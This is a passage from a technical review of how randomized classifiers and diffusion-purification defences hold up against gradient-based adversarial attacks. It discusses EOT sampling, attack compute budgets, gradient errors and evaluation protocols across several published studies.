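The main experiments used six models. Four were small networks for FashionMNIST: a Bayesian neural network, an "infinite mixture" with the same architecture but a different training objective and more variable predictions, and two networks that add Gaussian noise to the image, with variances of 0.05 and 0.1. The other two were large residual networks for CIFAR-10 with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6. Every prediction averaged 100 draws unless the experiment varied that number.

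Most of the attacks took a single step with an ℓ2 limit on the perturbation, using between 1 and 100 draws, and in some cases 1,000. Accuracy fell for every model as the number of draws rose, but five or more draws barely improved on one for the network with less input noise, and 1,000 barely improved on 100 for the Bayesian network.

The published gradient statistics roughly explain this. FashionMNIST images have 784 pixels, so the average spread per pixel gives an estimate of the gradient variance V. The ratio of V to the squared length of the mean gradient is about 0.8 for the network with less input noise, 3 for the Bayesian network and 28 for the infinite mixture. The cosine formula from 2017–2018 then gives a cosine between a single draw and the mean gradient of about 0.74, 0.51 and 0.18, respectively. With 100 draws, even the infinite mixture reaches 0.88. These ratios come from averages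 over many images, so individual images may differ a lot.

An extra experiment on CIFAR-100 used an adversarially trained network with random values in its last layer. Increasing the number of attack draws from one to ten lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 43.9% and raised the average cosine between the attack and the inference gradient from 0.20 to 0.27.

The cosines stayed below 1 in all the experiments, which Däubener and Fischer attribute to the randomness at inference. However, some of the attacks would also have cosines below 1 on a deterministic model. The CIFAR-100 attack had an ℓ∞ budget, so it followed the signs of the gradient, and a vector with normally distributed entries has a cosine of only 0.80 with its own signs. Several other attacks increased the cross-entropy loss, which depends on all the wrong classes, while the cosine compares the attack with the gradient for one of them.

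The choice of loss also affected accuracy. The infinite mixture's predictions are often so confident that its loss has almost no gradient. Däubener and Fischer's attack became stronger when they targeted its average logits instead, so some of its apparent robustness came from an unsuitable loss. The same change didn't help against the Bayesian network.

A one-step attack is a weak test, so Däubener and Fischer repeated the comparison with 100 steps of PGD, each one-fiftieth of the perturbation budget. Accuracy was lower than under the one-step attack, but more draws per step still made the attack stronger, and the more variable models still kept higher accuracy. However, the runs with more draws computed more gradients in total (500 per image with five draws per step, against 100 with one). Däubener and Fischer note that a few draws per step may be enough for an iterative attack.

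### What unlimited attack draws leave behind

Even if the attacker knew the mean gradient exactly, the gradient at inference would come from a finite number of draws and point in a different direction, so the cosine between the two would stay below 1. Däubener and Fischer conclude from this that the advantage of randomness "can be decreased but not fully counterbalanced".

But the distance to the boundary depends on the cosine multiplied by the gradient norm, and noise changes both. The product is the amount by which the margin falls per unit of distance along the attack. Because the attack draws and inference draws are independent, its expected value is

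E[ ‖g‖ · cos α ] = ⟨ μ, E[δ/‖δ‖] ⟩

where μ is the mean gradient and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The number of inference draws does not appear on the right-hand side. With unlimited attack draws, a one-step ℓ2 attack on the margin points exactly along μ, and the right-hand side becomes ‖μ‖.

The example can be extended to show the effect by keeping the margin at 1, giving the mean gradient a length of 2, and setting V to 100 times that length squared. The table uses the cosine approximation from 2017–2018 for both sets of draws. Its last column is the margin divided by the expected fall per unit of distance.

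| Attack draws | Cosine, 1 inference draw | Cosine, 100 inference draws | Distance to the boundary, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With one inference draw, the cosine never rises above 0.10, which would protect the model well on its own, but the gradient of a single draw is about ten times as long as the mean gradient because most of its length is noise. The two effects cancel, so the boundary is 0.5 away, exactly as it would be for a deterministic model with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2.

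So the robustness that remains after unlimited attack draws comes largely from the flatness of the averaged classifier. If ‖μ‖ is small, the attacker has to move the image a long way, but a deterministic model with the same average scores would be just as flat. Däubener and Fischer do not state this conclusion, which is inferred from their algebra. It concerns the average effect of a short step. Whether a particular image is misclassified also depends on chance variation in the margin and the gradient, which can keep an image near the boundary correctly classified or cause the model to misclassify it. The inference also does not cover how the gradient changes further from the original image, which an iterative attack can exploit.

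The fixed-seed experiments of Lucas and colleagues, in which smoothed models stayed about as robust without fresh randomness, support the inference.

Parametric noise injection, a 2019 defence, adds noise of a learned strength inside the network. In earlier tests, its accuracy under attack levelled off above that of a comparable deterministic network, and Däubener and Fischer suggest that the leftover angle might explain this. A simpler explanation is that the original attack was too weak. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) point out in *GradDiv* that the defence's designers had not tested it with EOT. In the *GradDiv* tests on CIFAR-10, the defence kept 34.8% accuracy under a combination of attacks that included EOT, while a deterministic network with adversarial training kept 35.4%.

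### Why the number of inference draws hardly matters

When a model averages more draws at inference, its gradient lies closer to the one that the attacker estimated. The identity above implies that this shouldn't make the model easier to attack on average, because the inference gradient gets shorter as the angle between the two narrows. Däubener and Fischer tested this with 100 attack draws and a single step.

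| Model | Without attack, 1 inference draw | Without attack, 100 draws | Under attack, 1 draw | Under attack, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
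| Dropout 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

Five of the six models changed by less than one point under attack. The infinite mixture gained 3.3 points, but it also gained 6.6 points without an attack, so the extra draws mainly corrected mistakes it was already making. A designer can therefore choose the number of inference draws for accuracy and speed. The result applies to models that average their scores, and Däubener and Fischer note that it does not directly cover majority voting.

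The CIFAR-10 perturbations were very small, with an ℓ2 length of 0.3. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the 47% in the last row can't be compared with the robust accuracies that other papers report at 8/255.

### Training for scattered gradients

If a high gradient variance and a short mean gradient both make attacks harder, a designer can train a model to have them. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, did this with a Bayesian network. They rescaled the gradient of each draw to length 1, leaving only its direction u. The total variance of the directions is then

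E‖u‖² − ‖E[u]‖² = 1 − ‖E[u]‖²

so increasing the variance and shortening the mean are the same thing. Bender and colleagues added the squared length of the mean direction to the training loss as a penalty.

This raises measured robustness in two ways, which a single accuracy figure does not separate. It makes the estimated gradient noisier, which an attacker can overcome by drawing more samples. It may also flatten the averaged classifier, an effect that remains however many samples the attacker draws. The flattening is not guaranteed, because the penalty controls only the directions of the individual gradients, which can still grow longer during training.

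On MNIST's handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 0.9% to 55.2%. Two more penalties, which spread the gradient over more pixels, raised it to 95.8%. But adversarial examples made on a different network reduced that last model's accuracy to 59.8%, so attackers did better without its gradients than with them. Bender and colleagues acknowledged this as a sign of gradient masking.

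They saw no such sign on CIFAR-10, but their results contain another sign of masking. Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom. Their best model, which also trained on adversarial examples made in advance, kept 73.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 73.0% at 0.07, nearly five times as large.

Lee and colleagues give a more direct reason for targeting the mean gradient. They show that a small step raises the expected loss in proportion to the dot product of the step and that gradient. If the gradients cancel out, no small step raises the expected loss much. They started from a Bayesian network with adversarial training and added penalties that scatter the gradients. On one MNIST image, this reduced the length of the mean direction from 0.64 to 0.15.

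They also varied the number of attack draws, which helps separate the two effects. The table shows how much adding the penalties changed accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | +6.8 points | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| STL10 (larger photographs), 0.03 | +8.8 | +8.3 | +7.3 |
| MNIST, 0.36 | +39.8 | +39.5 | +37.5 |
| MNIST, 0.30 | −4.2 | −4.7 | −5.1 |

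On CIFAR-10, almost all of the gain disappeared at 20 draws, so it came mainly from noise in the attacker's gradient estimate. An evaluator who stopped at five draws would have credited the penalties with nearly seven points of robustness. The gain on STL10 mostly survived, which fits a flatter average, though 20 draws may also have been too few there. On MNIST, the penalties helped a great deal at a budget of 0.36 but did harm at 0.30, the budget used in training.

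Against the MNIST model, the attack became weaker again beyond 20 draws per step. Noise in the estimate can't explain this, because more draws reduce it. Perhaps the exact mean gradient leads to a poor local peak that a noisier attack can escape, or perhaps 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, were too coarse. Lee and colleagues reported the result at 20 draws, the strongest attack they had found, but a longer attack with smaller steps would have been a better test.

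### When the mean gradient should vanish

In the extreme case, the mean gradient is zero. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves that very wide Bayesian networks approach this case under idealised conditions. For every set of weights that fits the data perfectly, another set fits equally well but has the opposite gradient at a given realistic image. These gradients cancel in the average, so the averaged network resists gradient-based attacks even though an attacker could fool each network drawn from it.

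Experiments had seemed to confirm this, with robust accuracies on MNIST of 97.0% and 93.8% for two ways of sampling the weights. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found that many of the gradients had vanished because the networks produced such large scores that the calculation overflowed and returned zero. The code also converted scores to probabilities twice. After they fixed these errors, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD fell to 2.2% and 0.1%. They dispute that the theorem describes these networks, but not the theorem itself.

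Feng and colleagues then trained Bayesian networks by four methods and compared them with deterministic ones, a comparison Däubener and Fischer did not make in their main experiments. The attack took 40 steps with 10 draws each, or 400 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the Bayesian networks kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy and the deterministic network kept 4.7%. On FashionMNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the Bayesian networks kept 4.3% to 6.7% and two deterministic networks kept 4.6% and 8.0%. Randomness in the weights gave these models no measurable advantage, and Feng and colleagues found no need for more than 10 draws per step.

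An attacker may not need that many samples. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) proposed setting every weight to its average value and attacking the resulting deterministic network, which takes one gradient per step. Like ignoring the pruning in stochastic activation pruning, this removes the noise but introduces some bias, because the output of a network with average weights is not exactly the average output of the sampled networks.

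## 2022–2026: diffusion purification, where each gradient is expensive

For most of the defences covered so far, the gradient for one draw took about one forward and one backward pass through a classifier. Diffusion purification puts a second network in front of the classifier and may run it a hundred times per image, so each draw takes far more computation. Nie and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022 and reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Later attacks reduced this to below 50%, mainly by computing better gradients.

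### How purification works

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding noise to clean images and having a network estimate that noise. DiffPure combines a ready-made model of this kind with an ordinary classifier. For each prediction, it goes through three stages:

1. **Adding noise.** It mixes the image x with a random noise image ε to get √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε. The constant ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original image survives.
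2. **Denoising.** The network estimates the noise in the current image, and the defence removes a small part of it. On CIFAR-10 this happens 100 times.
3. **Classifying.** The classifier labels the cleaned image.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a noise schedule in which √ᾱ is about 0.95 at this setting and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest permitted perturbation. More noise would hide more of the perturbation but also destroy more of the image.

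The original version also adds a little fresh noise after every denoising step except the last, so one prediction uses about 100 random noise images. A common alternative, deterministic denoising, adds no noise after the first stage and can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps.

### One gradient through a hundred steps

To get the gradient for one draw, the attacker holds all of its noise images fixed and differentiates from the loss back to the original pixels. If J₁ is the derivative of the last denoising step's output with respect to its input, and J_N that of the first step, the chain rule gives

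∇ₓ L = √ᾱ · J_Nᵀ · … · J₂ᵀ · J₁ᵀ · (gradient at the cleaned image)

The backward pass never writes out these matrices, but it needs the network's internal values from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that depth is also a problem, because the gradient may vanish or explode as it passes back through thousands of layers. Their attack adds a second objective at intermediate steps, which pushes the partly cleaned image away from the noised image at the same noise level. The gradient of this objective passes back through fewer steps. They report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 20 points lower under their attack, which also computes gradients through the full process, than under earlier attacks.

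Attackers have used four main ways to obtain the gradient:

- **The adjoint method** treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient, without storing the network's internal values. It is exact in theory, but a numerical solver has to approximate the equation. In practice it trades accuracy for memory. DiffPure's designers used it in their own evaluation.
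- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker differentiates through the short process and then tests the image on the full defence. This trades accuracy for both memory and time.
- **Gradient checkpointing** stores only the partly cleaned images between steps. On the way back, it recomputes the values inside one segment, uses them and deletes them. This trades time for memory and loses no accuracy. (If a segment covers several steps, the recomputation has to reuse the original noise.) The version by Kang and colleagues cut memory use more than tenfold.
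- **BPDA**, usually with the identity function as the substitute, needs the least memory, but its gradient ignores how the purifier responds to changes in the image.

The table counts the passes through the denoising network for one gradient of a 100-step defence.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | about 200 | about 100 | Numerical solver |
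| Surrogate with 20 steps | 20 | 20 | Different denoising process |
| Checkpointing | about 200 | 100 | Rounding only |
| BPDA with the identity | 100 | 0 | Purifier's response ignored |

### Wrong gradients

Lee and Kim tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step. BPDA and AutoAttack also used 20 draws but took 100 steps.

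| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 90.07% |
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradient | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradient | 63.60% |
| PGD, surrogate gradient (20 denoising steps) | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient with the surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points at the same number of PGD steps and draws. Most of this drop probably came from errors in the adjoint gradient. But the surrogate also adds noise fewer times, so its gradients may vary less between draws.

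A test with deterministic denoising separates the two explanations. The defence used ten denoising steps, and its only randomness was the noise added at the start. The adjoint method left 70.47% accuracy, while ordinary backpropagation through the same ten steps left 35.96%. Both attacks faced the same randomness, so the 34.5-point gap came from errors in the adjoint method's gradients. Averaging more draws would not have closed it, just as averaging could not make up for the badly trained BPDA networks in the attack on BaRT.

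The adjoint method also gave misleading results for SODEF, a deterministic defence that adds a block designed to pull perturbed inputs back to a stable point. The underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the block seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with exact gradients it fell to 49.28%, so the block made the classifier less robust.

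A surrogate can also be too coarse. Against the original DiffPure, attacks using surrogates with 20, ten and four steps left accuracy at 46.84%, 50.12% and 62.93%. With deterministic denoising, a four-step surrogate left it at 36.41%, almost as low as the exact gradient did. Random denoising seems to work badly in a few large steps, which would make a short random surrogate a poor copy of the defence. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that cutting random denoising from 100 steps to five lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 90.49% to 68.75%. With deterministic denoising, that accuracy stayed above 91% even with a single step.

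BPDA had the worst effect on design choices. GDMP, another purification defence from 2022, purifies the image four times and steers each round towards the original input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, the unsteered version and two steered versions all kept 74% to 76% accuracy. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, the unsteered version kept 38.44%, and the steered versions kept 24.06% and 6.88%. Steering brought back part of the perturbation, which BPDA could not reveal because it never differentiates through the purifier.

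### Noisy gradients

The gap between AutoAttack and PGD has a different cause. Both attacks used surrogate gradients and 20 draws, but accuracy was 16.8 points higher under AutoAttack. AutoAttack takes fewer steps and is susceptible to the early-stopping and step-size problems already seen with random transforms. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with full gradients on a version with deterministic denoising. Accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, so better gradients did not close the gap.

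On deterministic networks with adversarial training, Lee and Kim found the opposite order, with accuracy about 3 to 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, though PGD took only 20 steps there. They also found that AutoAttack fell further behind PGD as they increased the noise that the purifier adds, as one would expect if noise is the problem.

None of this measures how much the noise still weakens PGD itself. An average over 20 draws could point close to the mean gradient or far from it, and the 46.84% figure is consistent with either.

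### The cost of 200 steps and 20 draws

The protocol takes 200 × 20 = 4,000 gradients through the whole defence for each image, or about 2 million for the 512 test images. On a deterministic model, 200 steps of PGD take 200 gradients per image, or about 100,000 for the same test set.

Those totals do not include the denoising steps. With a 20-step surrogate, 4,000 gradients take 80,000 forward passes through the denoising network and as many backward passes. Li and colleagues, who used gradient checkpointing on the full 100-step defence, count 400,000 calls to the network per image. That is about 205 million calls for 512 images, not counting recomputation or backward passes.

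Lee and Kim report that one experiment with 30 denoising steps took almost ten days on an A100 GPU. If the experiment used their usual 512 images, running it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than six months.

The small test set adds uncertainty that the published error bars do not include. Lee and Kim report 46.84% ± 1.44, where the 1.44 is the spread over five runs on the same 512 images. A different random sample of 512 would typically change the result by about 2.2 points. This sampling error matters little when comparing two attacks on the same images, but more when comparing the result with a leaderboard score measured on all 10,000.

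### Attacks cut to fit the hardware

On ImageNet, where each pass takes longer, Lee and Kim shortened the attack from 200 steps to 20. Under this shorter attack, DiffPure kept 38.71% accuracy at 4/255, while three adversarially trained networks kept 28% to 39%. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure did much worse than adversarially trained networks under the 200-step attack.

The shorter attack may explain much of this reversal. Li and colleagues ran 200 steps on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which should be easier to classify than the usual 1,000 classes. Even so, DiffPure kept only 22.2% accuracy, against 47.2% and 50.3% for two adversarially trained networks at the same budget. This evidence is indirect, because the studies also differed in their denoising, gradients and choice of adversarially trained networks, but it is still good reason to distrust a 20-step result.

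Lee and Kim's own defence is even harder to test. It purifies each image eight times, with 470 denoising steps in total, and averages ten such runs. They tried six surrogates on CIFAR-10 and reported the lowest accuracy, 55.82%, which came from a surrogate with seven denoising steps. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had designed an attack specifically for this defence.

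Räber and colleagues mainly studied deterministic defences that compress and reconstruct an image, but they also tried to attack this purifier on ImageNet. Training a network to imitate it for a BPDA attack took about 2,000 GPU hours. At 8/255, accuracy was 69% on the attacked images and 68% on the originals, so the gradients were useless at that budget.

They then ran PGD with EOT for 100 steps on a weakened version with nine denoising steps. This side experiment took two A100s two days for 64 images. Accuracy fell to about 20% after allowing for the images that the defence had already misclassified. At that speed, one A100 handles 16 images a day and would need more than eight years for the 50,000 images used in most of the study's other tests. The team left out diffusion-based compression altogether because of the compute required.

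Some designers try to make their defences take less compute to attack. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proposed a purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the image that most influence the classifier. An early version repeated part of the process up to 20 times at each denoising step. They replaced the repeats with one extra network call and report a 90% cut in time and memory, enough to compute the gradient on a 24-gigabyte GPU. Their evaluation still follows the 2023 protocol, with 512 images, surrogate gradients, 20 draws, and 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet.

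Kayhan and Yan (October 2026) used a much smaller attack in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. Their defence for synthetic-speech detectors purifies each recording lightly, checks how much the detector's score changes, and purifies the recording strongly only if the change is large. The attacker alters fake recordings so that they pass as genuine.

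The attack used BPDA with the identity function because backpropagation through the purifier was judged too demanding. On two of the three detectors, it took 20 steps with eight draws per step. That makes 160 gradients per attacked recording, one twenty-fifth of the 4,000 in the image protocol. The test set had 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, and the attack altered only the fake ones.

The study reports equal error rates, the error at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. On one detector, the attack raised this rate to 64.17% with no defence, 26.67% with DiffPure and 25.00% with the new method. On the other, it raised the rate to 23.33%, 14.17% and 13.33%, respectively. Each class had 120 recordings, so one recording accounts for 0.83 points, and the new method's lead over DiffPure is about two recordings on the first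 detector and one on the second.

A stronger attack could change these results substantially. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81% accuracy against BPDA with the identity, while a better gradient lowered that to 47%. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might weaken their defence further. But on the first detector, light purification takes about 6 seconds per recording and strong purification about 42, so even with BPDA, 4,000 draws would take between 7 and 54 hours per recording.

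### Does a bigger attack help?

*ADBM* contains the most direct evidence that 200 steps and 20 draws might be enough. Li and colleagues used checkpointed gradients to attack the 100-step DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, then doubled either the draws or the steps.

| PGD steps | Draws per step | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 45.83% ± 1.27 |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 45.64% ± 1.14 |
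| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 46.16% ± 1.33 |

Doubling the computation made no measurable difference, so an evaluator running this attack on this defence can reasonably stop at 4,000 gradients. The surrogate also performed fairly well. Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% accuracy with a smaller classifier and 51.13% with a larger one, so the full gradient lowered accuracy by between 1 and 5 points, depending on which classifier makes the fairer comparison.

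The result does not show that DiffPure's true robust accuracy is near 46%. With three runs per setting and a spread of over a point, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of one or two points. The step size also stayed fixed at 0.007, or about 1.8 levels. This is close to the 2 levels in the one-pixel example from 2017–2018, where a longer attack did not help. Accuracy could therefore stay flat between 200 and 400 steps even if noise were limiting the attack.

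Doubling the draws is a better test for noise, but it isn't very sensitive. In the one-pixel example, going from 20 to 40 draws raises the average shift only from 6.1 to 6.9 levels out of 8. A run with several hundred draws, or with much smaller steps, would be more informative.

A different attack might also succeed where a longer one does not. An attack with momentum and a better loss did so against the random-transform defence of Sitawarin and colleagues. More computation also does not always make an attack stronger. In tests with an ℓ2 budget, Li and colleagues ran two older attacks, C&W and DeepFool, for 1,000 steps with 20 draws each. These used five times as many gradients as PGD but left DiffPure with 74.8% and 78.3% accuracy, compared with 60.8% under PGD.

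A more thorough test has become practical, at least for deterministic denoising. Li and colleagues found that with this method, DiffPure's robust accuracy was about 41% with either 100 denoising steps or one, so the extra steps added computation for the attacker without measurably improving protection. Against a five-step version, 200 PGD steps with 200 draws each would take 200,000 calls to the denoising network per image, half as many as the original test of the 100-step defence.

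## 2024–2025: what an averaged gradient misses and what counts as a successful attack

When Li and colleagues doubled the number of steps or draws, DiffPure's accuracy stayed near 46%. This could reflect real robustness or a weakness that attacks using averaged gradients miss. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* examined this by giving the attacker the exact random values the model would use at test time.

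### Giving the attacker the random values

The experiment attacked a DiffPure-style defence on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The attacker could know the noise added at the start, the noise added during denoising, both or neither.

| Random values known to the attacker | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
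| All | 16.80% |

For an attacker who knows every random value the model uses, the model is deterministic. A second version, with deterministic denoising, lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the noise added at the start.

These results count against the usual explanation of purification, which is that the added noise overwhelms the perturbation. The model adds just as much noise when the attacker knows the noise values, so any protection from this effect should remain. Accuracy in that case was only 16.80%, compared with 0% for the undefended classifier.

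The 30-point gap is probably somewhat too large, because the attack without this knowledge was short, averaging ten draws per step for a total of 200 gradients per image. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, accuracy fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. A longer attack with known values might also have lowered accuracy further.

Averaging helped the ordinary attack. With 20 steps, DiffPure kept 69.04% accuracy against one draw per step and 55.96% against ten. Three other purifiers lost 12 or 13 points. The ten-draw attacks also computed ten times as many gradients. As the number of draws grew, the attack's direction moved closer to the direction an attacker with known values would choose, but the gains shrank.

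### One perturbation for all draws, or one for each

A first-order calculation explains why averaging cannot close this gap. Let g be the gradient from a single draw. For a small perturbation δ, the expected loss rises by about ⟨δ, E[g]⟩. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the mean gradient's sign, so the rise is at most

ε ‖E[g]‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An attacker who knows the random values can choose a separate perturbation for each draw by following the sign of that draw's own gradient. The expected rise is then

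ε E‖g‖₁

The bound using E‖g‖₁ is never smaller than the one using ‖E[g]‖₁, because positive and negative entries cancel in E[g] but not in E‖g‖₁. On a deterministic model, the two bounds are equal.

For the pixel used in earlier examples, whose gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a shared perturbation can raise the expected loss by 0.1ε. Separate perturbations can raise it by 0.80ε, eight times as much. An attacker with unlimited draws learns the mean exactly and still gets only 0.1ε. (Both bounds hold only over distances short enough for the gradients to stay roughly constant.)

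Whether the larger bound measures robustness fairly depends on who can learn the random values. The usual white-box threat model lets the defender keep them secret, and an attacker who cannot predict them cannot match the perturbation to the draw. Under that model, 16.80% is not the defence's robust accuracy. It is not a lower bound on robust accuracy either, because a stronger attack with known values might reduce the figure further.

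The larger bound is fair if the random values can leak. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* mentions an attacker who knows the seed of the random number generator, which is plausible if the defender uses a fixed or guessable seed. A cryptographic generator would prevent this. Even then, the experiment is useful for diagnosis because it measures how much of the robustness depends on keeping those values secret.

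Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, make the same distinction, defining genuine robustness as what remains when the random values are fixed and attributing the rest to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. They found some genuine robustness, since purification with fixed values shrank a neighbourhood of slightly different images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh values for each image, the radius instead grew to 3.28.

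"Masking" seems the wrong word for the rest when the values are secret, because every draw may have a perturbation that works against it even if no single perturbation works against most draws.

### Three ways to count a success

Even with secret values, the result depends on how the evaluator counts errors. Let p be the probability that the model misclassifies a given perturbed image on a fresh draw. An evaluator can use three tests:

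- **One fresh draw.** The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the image on one new draw, which happens with probability p.
- **Any of N.** The attack succeeds if at least one of N draws gives an error, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
- **Majority vote.** The attack succeeds if the vote over several draws picks a wrong class. With two classes and 11 draws, this takes at least six errors.

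| Error rate per draw (p) | One fresh draw | Any of 10 | Majority of 11, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | 92% |

With more than two classes, the wrong votes may be split among several classes, so the true class can win with fewer than half the votes.

Testing on one fresh draw fits a system that classifies each input once and gives the attacker a single attempt. Any-of-N fits a system that allows retries. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory door whose face recognition allows five attempts. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) gives the example of spam and phishing filters, where an attacker can resubmit the same message without limit. Majority voting fits a defender who can run several predictions per input.

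With one image and two classes, all three success rates rise with p, so the same perturbation is best for all of them. The tests differ in how large p has to be. Under any-of-N, the attacker can stop once p reaches about 30%, or submit several images aimed at different groups of draws. Under majority voting, p has to pass 50%, and with many classes it helps to push the draws towards the same wrong class. An attack on the expected loss doesn't match any of these aims exactly, because the loss also rises when an already misclassified draw becomes more wrong.

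In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single test draw underestimates the risk from resubmission. If p is 30%, a single draw comes out correct 70% of the time, and an evaluator might record the image as safe even though its chance of surviving ten attempts is only 3%. They prove that an unbiased estimate of survival over M attempts needs at least M test draws. For example, if three of 20 test draws are errors, the estimated chance of surviving ten attempts is the chance that ten of those draws, picked at random, contain no error, which is 10.5%.

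### DiffHammer: when useful directions cancel

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new attack, based on the idea that a perturbation that works on some draws may not work on others. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1.5 in the other 40%. The mean is zero, so EOT gives the attacker no direction for that pixel, and averaging more draws only brings the estimate closer to zero. An attacker who ignored the 40% would brighten the pixel. If similar changes to other pixels fooled the whole 60% group, p would be 60%, enough to win about 75% of two-class majority votes over 11 draws.

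They prove a general version for two groups of draws. If the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart, attacking the average works less well than attacking one group alone. The proof assumes that each group's loss is strongly concave, meaning that it curves down from a single peak. This is a strong assumption for a neural network.

DiffHammer looks for the largest group of draws that one perturbation could fool. At each step, it does the following:

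1. It purifies the image ten times with fresh noise, classifies the results and computes the classifier's gradient at each purified image. These gradients do not pass through the diffusion model, so they take little computation.
2. It uses a linear estimate to find one small change that would fool as many of the ten draws as possible. Each draw gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how likely that change is to fool it.
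3. It averages the gradients with these weights, then passes the result back through the diffusion model for one representative draw.

The last step is another approximation, which replaces ten backward passes through the purifier with one. Using all ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy by a further 3.5 points. The attack also mixes in the gradient from the previous step, much as momentum does.

The table gives results on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Each attack ran for up to 150 steps. The "average" columns give the mean accuracy over ten draws, which estimates the same quantity as the test with one fresh draw.

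| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, any of 10 | GDMP, average | GDMP, any of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

On DiffPure, DiffHammer came close to its final average after 20 steps, and PGD did not reach that level in 150. DiffHammer was therefore stronger and faster than EOT in this comparison.

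It is less clear that selecting draws was the reason. Two attacks designed to transfer between networks, which select nothing, left DiffPure with averages of 45.04% and 45.64%. That is about three quarters of DiffHammer's improvement over PGD. The published ablations do not include a version with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of selection. However, the variance-reducing attack by Xiong and colleagues left 59.12%, worse than plain PGD, which fits the view that noise was not the only problem. (Wang and colleagues had adapted that attack to use approximate gradients.)

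DiffHammer's advantage over PGD disappeared when the classifier behind DiffPure was adversarially trained. Robust accuracy was 53.30% under PGD and 53.65% under DiffHammer, both below the classifier's 60.0% without a purifier.

The absolute figures may also be too low, because the published algorithm checks ten draws at every step and returns the lowest robustness score it finds for the image. If an image had a constant error rate of 30%, the worst of 150 such checks would usually have at least seven errors out of ten. Retesting the chosen image on new draws would remove this bias. The ranking of the attacks is more trustworthy, provided they all used the same procedure.

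### DiffBreak: corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues found errors in the code that earlier studies had used to differentiate through purifiers. Most of them are unrelated to noise:
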